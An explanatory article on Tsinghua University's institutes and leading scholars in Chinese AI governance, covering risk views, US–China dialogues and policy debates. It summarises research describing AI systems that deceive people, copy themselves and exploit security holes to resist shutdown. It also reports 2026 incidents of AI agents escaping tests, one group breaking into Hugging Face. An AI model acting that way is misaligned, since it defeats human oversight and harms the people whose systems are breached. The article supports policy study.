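# Tsinghua University's role in Chinese AI governance and safety

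## The institutes and people that make Tsinghua a centre of AI governance work

Tsinghua University is a public university in north-west Beijing, founded in 1911 and overseen by the Ministry of Education. It is one of China's leading schools of science and engineering. Several of the country's best-known advocates of AI safety work there, including a Turing Award winner, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and a former president of the search company Baidu. They work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and informal understandings through which people try to steer the technology.

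Much of what they discuss concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They often discuss loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), when researchers at the American developer Anthropic warned of this risk in 2026, the warning drew attention in China, where policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. Since 2023, several countries have set up AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study risks from advanced AI and, in some countries, test for them.

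The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a policy text on the *anquan* of AI may be about runaway systems, hackers or political stability. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations. Calling these "safety" evaluations in English would mislead readers, because they serve mainly to keep out politically sensitive content, as *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out.

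### Why academics, and why these ones

Academics are often the main channels for policy ideas in China's system of government. They supply technical expertise and knowledge of foreign practice, and Singer and colleagues report that they frequently advise senior Communist Party leaders. One example is Da Wei, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua. Over two decades in think tanks and universities, Da has published dozens of academic papers and written hundreds of policy papers for the Chinese government, according to the Bush China Foundation's *Da Wei*.

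The Party also influences the university. University presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. A deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Party committee heads the management committee of the security think tank that Da directs. A Tsinghua professor who warns about AI is therefore more of an insider than an American campaigner might be, and officials listen partly because they regard the university as one of their own.

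Tsinghua's foreign ties are just as old. It began as a preparatory school for students bound for American universities and has kept up partnerships abroad ever since. About 80 percent of the students in its Schwarzman Scholars master's programme come from outside China. In July 2026 Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left Berkeley to lead a new Tsinghua institute for AI in chemistry and materials. The Wire China (2026) singled out his move among several recent departures of scientists from the United States.

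Tsinghua sometimes brings Chinese officials and foreigners together at its events. It runs the World Peace Forum with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, and more than 400 people attended the July 2026 session. The press release that AAP carried describes the forum as a non-governmental platform, though China's vice president, Han Zheng, gave the opening speech. Its contacts with both groups make Tsinghua well placed for Track II dialogue, which is unofficial talks between experts and former officials, unlike official (Track I) talks between governments.

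### I-AIIG and Xue Lan

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Tsinghua approved in April 2020, is the only one of the university's main institutes devoted entirely to AI governance. According to its *Overview*, I-AIIG aims to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership in the world and to give "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. Its partners include Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the Technical University of Munich and two United Nations agencies.

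The institute's ties to the UN have grown. In April 2026 the United Nations University opened a hub for ethical and responsible AI inside the institute, one of its first in mainland China (*United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub*, 2026). In July I-AIIG co-hosted an official side event at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and in September it took part in a session in New York during the General Assembly.

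Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, is a scholar of science and technology policy who helped run Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, later as its dean. According to the biographical note to Xue's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), in the summer of 2026 Xue was also dean of Schwarzman College, a member of a UN expert committee on public administration, and chair of the National Expert Committee on AI Governance, which advises the Chinese government.

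Two vice deans serve under Xue. One is Xiao Qian, who in December 2026 was also a deputy director of Tsinghua's security think tank and head of the university's Office of International Affairs. Liang Zheng, a public policy professor whom the press usually introduces as a vice dean, was still representing the institute in August 2026, at a series of lectures on AI ethics for more than 300 young competitors from around the world.

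I-AIIG also has an academic committee, led by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. In 2025, I-AIIG's Academic Members included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the best-known Western writers on the risk of losing control of AI.

### CISS and Fu Ying

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a foreign affairs think tank that opened on 7 November 2018. Its AI programme is one of several, and the others cover subjects such as the AUKUS defence pact and water in the Mekong basin. According to the think-tank directory On Think Tanks, CISS aims to advise policymakers on security problems and to improve foreign understanding of China's ideas and policies. The second aim is relevant when reading its work. When members of the AI programme travelled to New York in September 2026, CISS's *Events Exchanges* listed explaining China's "policy principles and positions" among their activities.

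The centre attracts guests from China and abroad. A seminar on military AI in July 2026 brought together the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences and the UN's disarmament research institute. In November the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, sent a delegation to discuss AI and biotechnology.

Fu Ying is the person foreigners associate with CISS. A career diplomat, Fu served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain, then as vice minister of foreign affairs, and is one of the highest-ranking women in the ministry's history. Sources differ on Fu's present title. China-US Focus' *Fu Ying* lists Fu as "Founding Chair". On Think Tanks names Fu as the head of CISS in 2021 and Da Wei as the head in 2023. In October 2026, CISS called Fu its "Director" in a notice about an Arctic conference in Reykjavík, where Fu led the Chinese delegation, but in December it listed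 Da as director and did not list Fu. Most likely, Da runs the centre and Fu, still active, remains its senior public figure.

### Andrew Yao's institutes

In 2004, China recruited the computer scientist Andrew Yao from Princeton to Tsinghua. Yao comes from Shanghai and grew up in Taiwan, then earned doctorates in physics at Harvard and computer science at Illinois and taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, according to IIIS. Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2000 for work on the theory of computation.

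A year later Yao started the undergraduate programme now called the Yao Class. Its students choose between computer science, artificial intelligence and quantum information. Yao personally oversees the curriculum and still teaches. The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) developed around the programme. Tsinghua University dates the institute to 30 December 2010, while IIIS gives the year as 2011. By January 2024 IIIS had trained over 600 undergraduates and 167 PhDs, and more than 60 of its alumni were teaching at leading universities worldwide.

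Others went into business. All three founders of Megvii, a company known for facial recognition, studied in the Yao Class, according to a Taiwanese profile of Yao by Chen (陳, 2026) in *知彼知己*. The programme matters to AI governance mainly because some of the people building AI in China are former students of Yao, who speaks about its dangers.

Tsinghua added a College of AI in April 2024, also under Yao. A year later he told students that the goal was to match MIT and Stanford. The college started from scratch, with professors on loan from other parts of the university. In June 2026 Yao was dean of both IIIS and the college (IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). Outside the university, he founded the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which brings academic research and industry together in fields such as robotics.

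### AIR and Zhang Yaqin

The Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) is the closest of these bodies to business. Tsinghua launched it in December 2020 to speed up the use of AI in industry and connect companies with the university, according to Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020). Its researchers work on areas including drug discovery, healthcare and autonomous driving.

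Zhang Yaqin founded AIR after a career in industry. The World Economic Forum's *Ya-Qin Zhang* lists sixteen years at Microsoft, where Zhang chaired Microsoft China and ran the firm's Asian research laboratory, followed by five as president of Baidu. Many profiles still call Zhang the dean of AIR, but they are outdated. By November 2026, Tsinghua AIR's *Research Team* listed Liu Yang, a specialist in language processing, as dean, and Zhang as founding dean and chair professor. The handover must be recent, because the institute's 2025 report still listed Zhang as dean. That report also highlights Zhang's Chinese Government Friendship Award, China's highest honour for foreign experts.

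In their published profiles, IIIS, the College of AI and AIR list talent, scientific breakthroughs and industrial upgrading as their aims, and none mentions AI safety. Yao and Zhang built their institutes for other purposes and took up AI safety as individuals with great standing.

Tsinghua's Institute for Intelligent Society Governance, led by the policy scholar Su Jun, studies the social effects of AI through long-running field experiments. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research, has argued for a "third-generation AI" that would combine the explicit knowledge of early systems with the data-driven learning of later ones to make AI more robust and easier to explain. AMiner, a database of scholars and papers that the computer scientist Tang Jie and colleagues built at Tsinghua, publishes reports that count and rank the world's AI research.

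### From 2018 to 2026

Tsinghua also first drew notice abroad in this field by counting and ranking. In July 2018, its China Institute for Science and Technology Policy published the *China AI Development Report*, which tried to measure the country's progress in AI. The report ranked China first in the world for AI papers and patents and second, behind the United States, for AI researchers, but much lower for top researchers. Foreign analysts valued it chiefly as a source of figures, and American think-tank papers about competition between the two countries soon cited its rankings.

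That summer Tsinghua opened an Institute for AI under Zhang Bo. Yao and Jeff Dean, a Google executive, took committee roles, as Yicai Global's *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician* reported. CISS opened in November, and in October 2019 it began a Track II dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. I-AIIG and AIR both date from 2020. An advisory body that Xue chaired drew up ethical norms for AI, which the science ministry published in 2021. The norms call for AI to remain under human control at all times.

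Frontier risks became a prominent concern in 2023. That October, Yao and Zhang, with Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and foreign scientists sign joint statements. In November, China took part in the first AI safety summit, held by Britain at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments announced their safety institutes. China's response, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), was introduced in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions that presents itself as the country's AI safety institute. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

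By 2026 the pace had picked up. In May the Chinese and American presidents agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. On 18 July CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists CISS and IIIS among the co-hosts. Three days later Tsinghua announced the launch of a Qingzhi AI safety hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽). In November the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. That same month, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The blogger jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail.

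Some of this sequence may be a success for Tsinghua, but outside observers disagree about whether the university's dialogues with foreign experts achieve anything. CISS and Brookings had held 14 rounds of talks by the time CISS reported the presidents' agreement, which suggests but doesn't prove that the talks contributed to it. Observers also disagree about whether the safety work at Tsinghua changes what the Chinese government and Chinese AI companies do. Singer and colleagues take a speech by Xi as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership, but they also think that Beijing backs the association mostly because it wants a place in international discussions, and that economic growth comes first at home.

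## What Tsinghua's leading figures say about AI risk and how to govern it

Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu and Xiao have all publicly warned of catastrophic or existential risks from AI, and all want China to work with foreigners on these risks. They propose different responses, some of which are hard to combine.

### Yao and Zhang on the dangers

Yao most recently listed the main risks of frontier AI in July 2026, when he opened CnAISDA's closed-door workshop in Shanghai. According to I-AIIG, he named misuse, long-horizon loss of control and cognitive erosion. Engineers use "long-horizon" for tasks that take an AI system many steps, so Yao probably meant that agents (systems that act on their own) could slip out of control during long tasks. Cognitive erosion presumably means that people become worse at thinking when they leave too much of it to machines. Yao said that isolation would not make AI safe.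 He wants researchers to build trust through open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing.

One of Yao's worries comes from his own field, the theory of computation, where researchers can often prove that an algorithm will give the right answer on every input. AI comes with no such guarantee, he told Jin (2025) in an interview for *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He thought this made safety work more urgent because artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, was arriving faster than expected.

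A month earlier he had said more bluntly that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The remark appears in MIRI's collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, so it has reason to pick alarming quotations. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao quoted Alan Turing on how unpredictable machines are and said AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage (Sun, 2024).

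In May 2023 Zhang told Chinese state television that nations should put safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances (CGTN, *AI safety and responsibility above all else*, 2023). He also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024 he proposed that developers spend 10 percent of their funds on studying risk. Yicai Global reported him as saying that the danger is still manageable while AI handles only information but will grow quickly once AI extends to physical and biological systems, so scientists and entrepreneurs must "simultaneously develop and govern". His call for companies to spend more on safety carries some extra weight because he is a former president of Baidu and such spending runs against companies' short-term interests.

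### What the *Science* paper asked for

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which Yao, Zhang and Xue co-authored, sets out a much more detailed programme. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

Bengio and colleagues describe how people might lose control of an AI system because of the way it was trained. Developers reward the system for certain results, but the reward seldom captures everything they want, so the system may learn to pursue the literal target. It will also meet situations that its training did not cover. A skilled system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself onto other servers or exploit security holes to keep people from stopping it. Bengio and colleagues say people might also lose control gradually, as companies and armies hand over more and more decisions because checking them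 is expensive and their rivals have stopped doing so.

They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That is more than three times Zhang's figure, which was for developers' funds in general. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They also wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, stating in advance what they would do if a model turned out to have a particular dangerous ability.

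Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to protect whistleblowers, monitor supercomputer use, and give outside auditors deep access to frontier models from the start of development. They also wanted governments to be ready to license, and even halt, the development of exceptionally capable systems.

The most demanding proposal was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within agreed limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already produce safety cases. The reasoning is that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because a slightly different setting or further training may bring the ability out. The developer should therefore have to prove that a model is safe before regulators treat it as safe.

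Being one of 25 authors on a paper shows what a person is willing to accept, but not much about who proposed what. The Tsinghua authors' support for the paper was also public in China. The university's public policy school published a full Chinese translation of Bengio and colleagues and named all three in the introduction. Xue also told a Chinese conference about the paper in April 2024, before it came out. He recalled that in 2020 some technologists had thought it too early to discuss governing AI, but said ChatGPT had since persuaded many experts that AGI might arrive much sooner (Geopolitechs (2024)).

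### Xue Lan's case for quick, revisable rules

Xue sorts the risks much as Yao does. At the end of July 2026, in an interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, he listed misuse, loss of control and systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. Loss of control worries him most, and he thinks it has already begun to appear. Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026) has the interview in English.

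Xue said that humanity must keep ultimate control, though people now often describe humans and AI as partners. He added that if AI began improving itself repeatedly without engineers, nobody could know how capable it would become, and he called this "a stage that must be avoided".

In the same interview, Xue praises Xi Jinping's "vision and foresight" and claims that no other country guides AI as proactively as China. These statements are weak evidence of what he believes, because a professor who advises the government can hardly say anything else in *People's Daily*. His remarks on self-improving AI are more informative because he brought up the subject himself. They also show that the Party's own newspaper was willing to print talk of a dangerous phase in AI and of a "pause button".

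Xue's main argument about governance is that law changes more slowly than technology. A law has to pass through rounds of deliberation, while large models have transformed the field in two or three years. In 2024 he also said that companies often don't know what worries the government, and officials often don't know what a new technology can do. He also pointed out that misusing AI costs much less than preventing misuse.

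His remedy is agile governance, which means regulating a fast-moving technology through quick, revisable measures. Xue explained it online on 29 April 2026 at a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026)). He said regulators should act fast, even if a rule is incomplete, and update it later. He also said government and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and look for risks together. In his view, officials should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is clear danger to the public interest (transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026)).

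Xue's example was China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Chinese regulators published draft rules for comment the following April and had the final version in force by August 2023. They softened the draft by removing a schedule of fines and exempting models that developers had not offered to the public. They also called the measures "interim", which left room for revision. The European Union chose to write one comprehensive law, which took over three years, and has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to the end of 2027.

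This is a good example of speed, but it is less informative about the risks that worry Xue most. The Interim Measures deal largely with content, and a regulator can correct a bad content rule the next year. Xue and his co-authors wrote in *Science* that loss of control may be irreversible, in which case there might be no chance to fix gaps in the rules later. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue that a system is safe before taking the risk.

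The two approaches can perhaps be combined. Bengio and colleagues suggested requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. These would be prepared in advance and take effect quickly. Xue's exception for clear danger might also cover frontier models. At the Capitol, but not to *People's Daily*, he admitted that China's system "still has weaknesses and problems".

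### The United Nations and its limits

Xue starts with the United Nations when he discusses global governance. It has 193 members, and he argues that a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure will face moral condemnation. In March 2026 he told a UN consultation that the UN's new dialogue on AI was "timely and important" (I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026)).

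In an October 2026 essay for Shandong's state broadcaster, Xue wrote that the UN is good at hearing all sides but lacks the resources to put decisions into practice, and that its strict procedures may not keep up with AI. The international AI summits set non-binding agendas.

Xue would therefore divide the work. The UN would focus on helping countries build their ability to use AI. Standards bodies and research institutes would handle technical matters, such as recognising each other's safety tests, and the great powers would settle the most sensitive questions among themselves. He warns that this division will only add to the fragmentation unless governments agree on how a standard or bargain reached in one place becomes valid in another.

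Parts of the essay read like official policy. Xue accuses technologically leading countries of presenting a technology blockade as governance, and credits Xi's proposals with filling a vacuum in safety governance. His discussion of the UN's weaknesses is better evidence of his own views, because China has traditionally preferred to work through the UN.

### Whether safety can be kept apart from rivalry

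Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Her colleague at CISS, Xiao (2026), has since made the case in detail in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao assumes that the two countries will go on competing.

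Xiao's best argument is that governments that distrust each other have more reason to talk, because distrust makes AI accidents more dangerous. If an AI system issues a false warning or launches a cyber operation that nobody ordered, a government that distrusts the other side may take this for an attack, and it may have only a short time to decide whether to retaliate. She therefore wants each government to name emergency contact points for AI incidents, which could later grow into a proper crisis channel.

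Xiao would start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, where she thinks early agreement is most likely. For example, the two governments could list kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and make their watermarks for AI-generated material compatible. A joint technical group could compare methods of testing models and reporting incidents. She also suggests work on protecting children and on AI's effects on jobs, which may be the least politically sensitive topics. In May she had called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. That month Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, proposed bringing Russia, France and Britain into the existing agreement that humans should control nuclear weapons, and working out more detailed rules.

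Xiao criticises her own government as well as Washington. She writes that Beijing has yet to set out a clear public agenda for the talks, and that this lets the Americans shape them. This criticism makes her more credible than a writer who only repeats the official position, though she also has an interest in more such dialogues because she is a leader of a think tank that holds them.

Xiao weakens her case by asking both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. If sanctions can spoil talks on safety, safety isn't really separate from the rivalry, and each government can use its willingness to talk as leverage.

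Yan Xuetong, Tsinghua's best-known realist scholar of international relations, sees the relationship as more competitive. He has described the digital age as a contest between two superpowers in which technological superiority matters most. If he is right, each government will judge a safety measure partly by how much it disadvantages the other. An article published by CISS partly shares this view, arguing that even defining AI risk has become "strategic gamesmanship". According to the article, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it.

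The reaction to the Capitol Hill panel supports the pessimists. Xue had told the audience that describing the US and China as being in an AI race was inaccurate, and that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Fox News reported that Sanders drew scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and a *Washington Post* editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard (Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*).

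Yet about two weeks later the two presidents agreed to hold talks, and Bessent himself said the aim of the talks was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xiao would begin with a very similar aim. Narrow cooperation seems possible even among people who reject her broader view of the relationship.

### Whether open models are safer

China's leading companies release many of their models as open-weight, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, Fu argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can find the faults. Yoshua Bengio accepted that problems are easier to spot in an open model, but replied that openness also lets criminals use the technology.

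Each side can cite events from 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face said it investigated the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, after more restricted American models had proved less useful. (Tang Jie of Tsinghua co-founded Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2.) Xiao writes that the model helped to contain the agents, a larger claim than that it helped with the forensic work afterwards. In August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of an isolated testing environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

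OpenAI's agents had also escaped, so the Kimi case doesn't show that open models are more likely to do so. But a company can withdraw a closed model afterwards or restrict who uses it, while it can't recall copies of an open model that strangers have already downloaded and perhaps modified. Fu's argument is therefore strongest for models whose worst faults are tolerable, and Bengio's for any model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

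"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the *Science* paper that Xue and other Tsinghua scholars co-wrote with Bengio, called for governments to be ready to require access controls for exceptionally capable systems and security strong enough to resist state hackers. Neither measure is much use for a model that anyone can download. In his October essay, however, Xue proposed a large training programme for developing countries built on the popularity of China's open models. He could reconcile the two positions by setting a capability level above which developers would keep their weights private.

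### Whether safety holds back growth

Xue usually denies that controlling risk conflicts with promoting development. At the UN consultation he called them "mutually reinforcing dimensions of the same agenda". He argues this most fully in a speech he published in July 2026, which compares AI with the car. Cars, he says, changed society only after people had built roads and introduced driving licences, traffic lights and insurance. AI likewise needs rules on data, auditing and liability before most industries can use it well. He notes that reports suggested years ago that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but it is still hard to settle who takes responsibility when lives are at stake.

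This argument is persuasive for hospitals and lorries, where customers and regulators will not accept a product they don't trust. It is weaker for a company training a frontier model, which may gain by neglecting safety while the rest of the world bears much of the risk. Bengio and colleagues, Xue among them, warned of this. In the October essay, Xue observes that most economies retreat when industrial competitiveness conflicts with regulatory ambition, citing Europe's postponement. His observation implies that the two don't always reinforce each other. He doesn't apply it to China, where Singer and colleagues found that growth has come first.

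### Whether anyone could pause

In October 2025 Yao signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks), according to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Zhang also signed. At the Capitol, the Beijing AI researcher Zeng Yi named Xue as another supporter. Stuart Russell, another signatory, said the proposal only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

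Signing this statement is compatible with Yao's role running an AI college, because it would not restrict most AI research. But it includes no method of enforcement. Xue was just as vague in July 2026. He said more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause, but when the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improving AI and did not answer.

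The politics of slowing AI development are discouraging. In February 2026, *China Daily* published Zeng's *Superintelligence development*, which argues for going slowly, with a note that his views were not necessarily the newspaper's. When Anthropic called for slower development later that year, *Global Times*, another state newspaper, dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. Donald Trump also dismissed similar warnings because he wanted to protect the American lead over China.

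A conditional halt is easier to defend than a general pause. Under the *Science* proposals, governments would stop a particular project when it showed worrying capabilities, and developers would know the rules beforehand. But each government would need to trust or verify that the other was stopping too. Xue expects a system for notifying each other of risks from frontier models to be a priority in the first US–China talks. Each side could use it to tell the other about dangers it had found, but a notification would not prove that anyone had stopped the work.

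## Tsinghua's AI dialogues with foreign experts, and whether they help

In September 2026 the Chinese and American governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. By then, experts from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution had been discussing AI and national security for almost seven years, and some of them had proposed a channel of this kind. The public record shows that the participants could reach officials, but not that officials acted on what they heard or that the talks led to the agreement.

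### How the talks between CISS and Brookings work

Fu Ying started the dialogue in October 2019 with John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. The teams wanted to learn how each country decides to use AI in national security systems, and whether the two sides could agree on limits, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024). Two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue.

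The teams meet in third countries and met online during the pandemic. They kept up two rounds a year even when relations were at their lowest, according to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024). Munich hosted the ninth round in February 2024 and the twelfth a year later. CISS had counted 14 rounds by June 2026.

The participants are scholars, technology specialists and former officials, such as Colin Kahl, who was US under secretary of defense for policy. The dialogues are unofficial but have ties to government. Xiao and Zhu report that the two think tanks invite official observers and send summaries to government departments. CISS also does research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance.

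Because there were few real cases of military AI to study, the teams worked through hypothetical ones. These included autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle. By April 2024, the two sides had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws of war. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

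### Two glossaries

Early on, the participants found they could not be sure what the other side meant by basic terms. Each team therefore wrote its own glossary, and the teams published both glossaries in parallel instead of negotiating a compromise text. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, told China Daily that the aim was to understand why the two sides define things differently.

The most revealing entry is "loss of control", which the Americans added in January 2026. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines it as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) starts with a similar definition, but also covers extremists who use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Western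 experts usually call this misuse, because the system has done what its user asked, whereas the Chinese entry counts it as loss of control over the knowledge.

This could confuse whoever staffs an incident channel. Suppose a Chinese official reports a "loss of control" after a chatbot has helped a terrorist make nerve gas. An American who receives the message might look for a system that has escaped from its developers.

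The two sides disagree more about autonomous weapons. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets on its own once activated, even if an operator can override it. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a Chinese government paper that would prohibit only "unacceptable" systems and regulate the rest. To count as unacceptable, a system must be lethal, need no human at any point in its mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that people cannot predict. A drone that chooses its own human targets but has an off switch would apparently escape the ban. Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits, so they would lose little by giving such weapons up.

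### Proposals for avoiding a crisis

Members of both teams also wrote a joint piece on military AI, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In it, Melanie Sisson of Brookings asks how governments should decide which dangers to tackle first. The usual method is to multiply an event's probability by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the technologies closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao of CISS prefers to start with those closest to deployment, while watching for sudden advances in less mature ones.

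Kahl's reply has the most practical suggestions. One is for each country to notify the other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and to share the safety lessons afterwards. This should make it less likely that one side mistakes an exercise for preparations to attack.

Kahl also explains why a stricter agreement would be hard to verify. The same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and an outside observer can hardly tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI. Inspections thorough enough to find out could expose military secrets. Notification avoids this problem because each government chooses what to reveal, but that also means a government could leave out the exercises that matter most.

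In June 2026 CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays that draws on the dialogue. In one essay, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes an emergency channel with a narrow purpose. The two militaries would use it to work out whether an anomaly is real, faked or spreading, and would leave the question of blame for later. They would exchange a short standard message giving the time, the sector affected, how sure they are about who is responsible, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem.

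In the same collection, Dong applies similar reasoning to deepfakes. She wants the two governments to have a few hours to check a suspicious video before they respond politically. Her precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up the year after the Cuban missile crisis, during which the Americans took close to twelve hours to receive and decode one message from Khrushchev. Dong notes that the hotline settled no fundamental dispute but gave leaders time to think on several occasions.

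### IDAIS and other meetings

IDAIS, which Yao and Zhang founded with Bengio and Russell, focuses more on dangerous AI systems than on war between states. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists asked governments to make developers register powerful models. They also wanted developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a proposal similar to the one in the *Science* paper.

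In March 2024, participants in the IDAIS meeting in Beijing named red lines that no AI system should cross. They said AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive its makers. That September in Venice, they called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed that countries prepare together for AI emergencies. The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on systems that deceive people. Its signatories asked developers for safety assurances and governments for red lines that others could verify. Tsinghua experts also signed the declaration from a fifth meeting, held in London in 2026.

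The early requests were mostly about what developers and national regulators should do. The later ones deal more with how countries could check on each other, which is the harder problem. Because the scientists sign as individuals, their statements are good evidence that Chinese and Western experts can agree on demanding measures, but only weak evidence that their governments would.

Tsinghua scholars meet foreigners in many other places:

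- The World Peace Forum is a larger and more diplomatic event.
- I-AIIG has held an annual forum on AI cooperation and governance since 2020, and took it to Hong Kong in 2023 and Singapore in 2024.
- Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by Bengio, and Xiao has used the 2026 edition to argue for talks on cyberattacks and biological weapons.
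- Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, reports on the Tsinghua scholars' work in its English newsletter.
- Xue and Zhang were two of the eight planners of Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, which sets out priorities for safety research.

### What the governments did

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May. This should have been a good opportunity for the unofficial dialogue to help, because it had been running for more than four years and Brookings had just published a list of suggested topics for the officials.

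The meeting went badly despite years of unofficial talks. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a conversation between two American participants in the dialogue, Ryan Hass calls it "shambolic". He says the diplomats had not prepared and the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

The strongest sign that the dialogues influenced policy came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had announced the same understanding seven months earlier, and both governments had been receiving their summaries.

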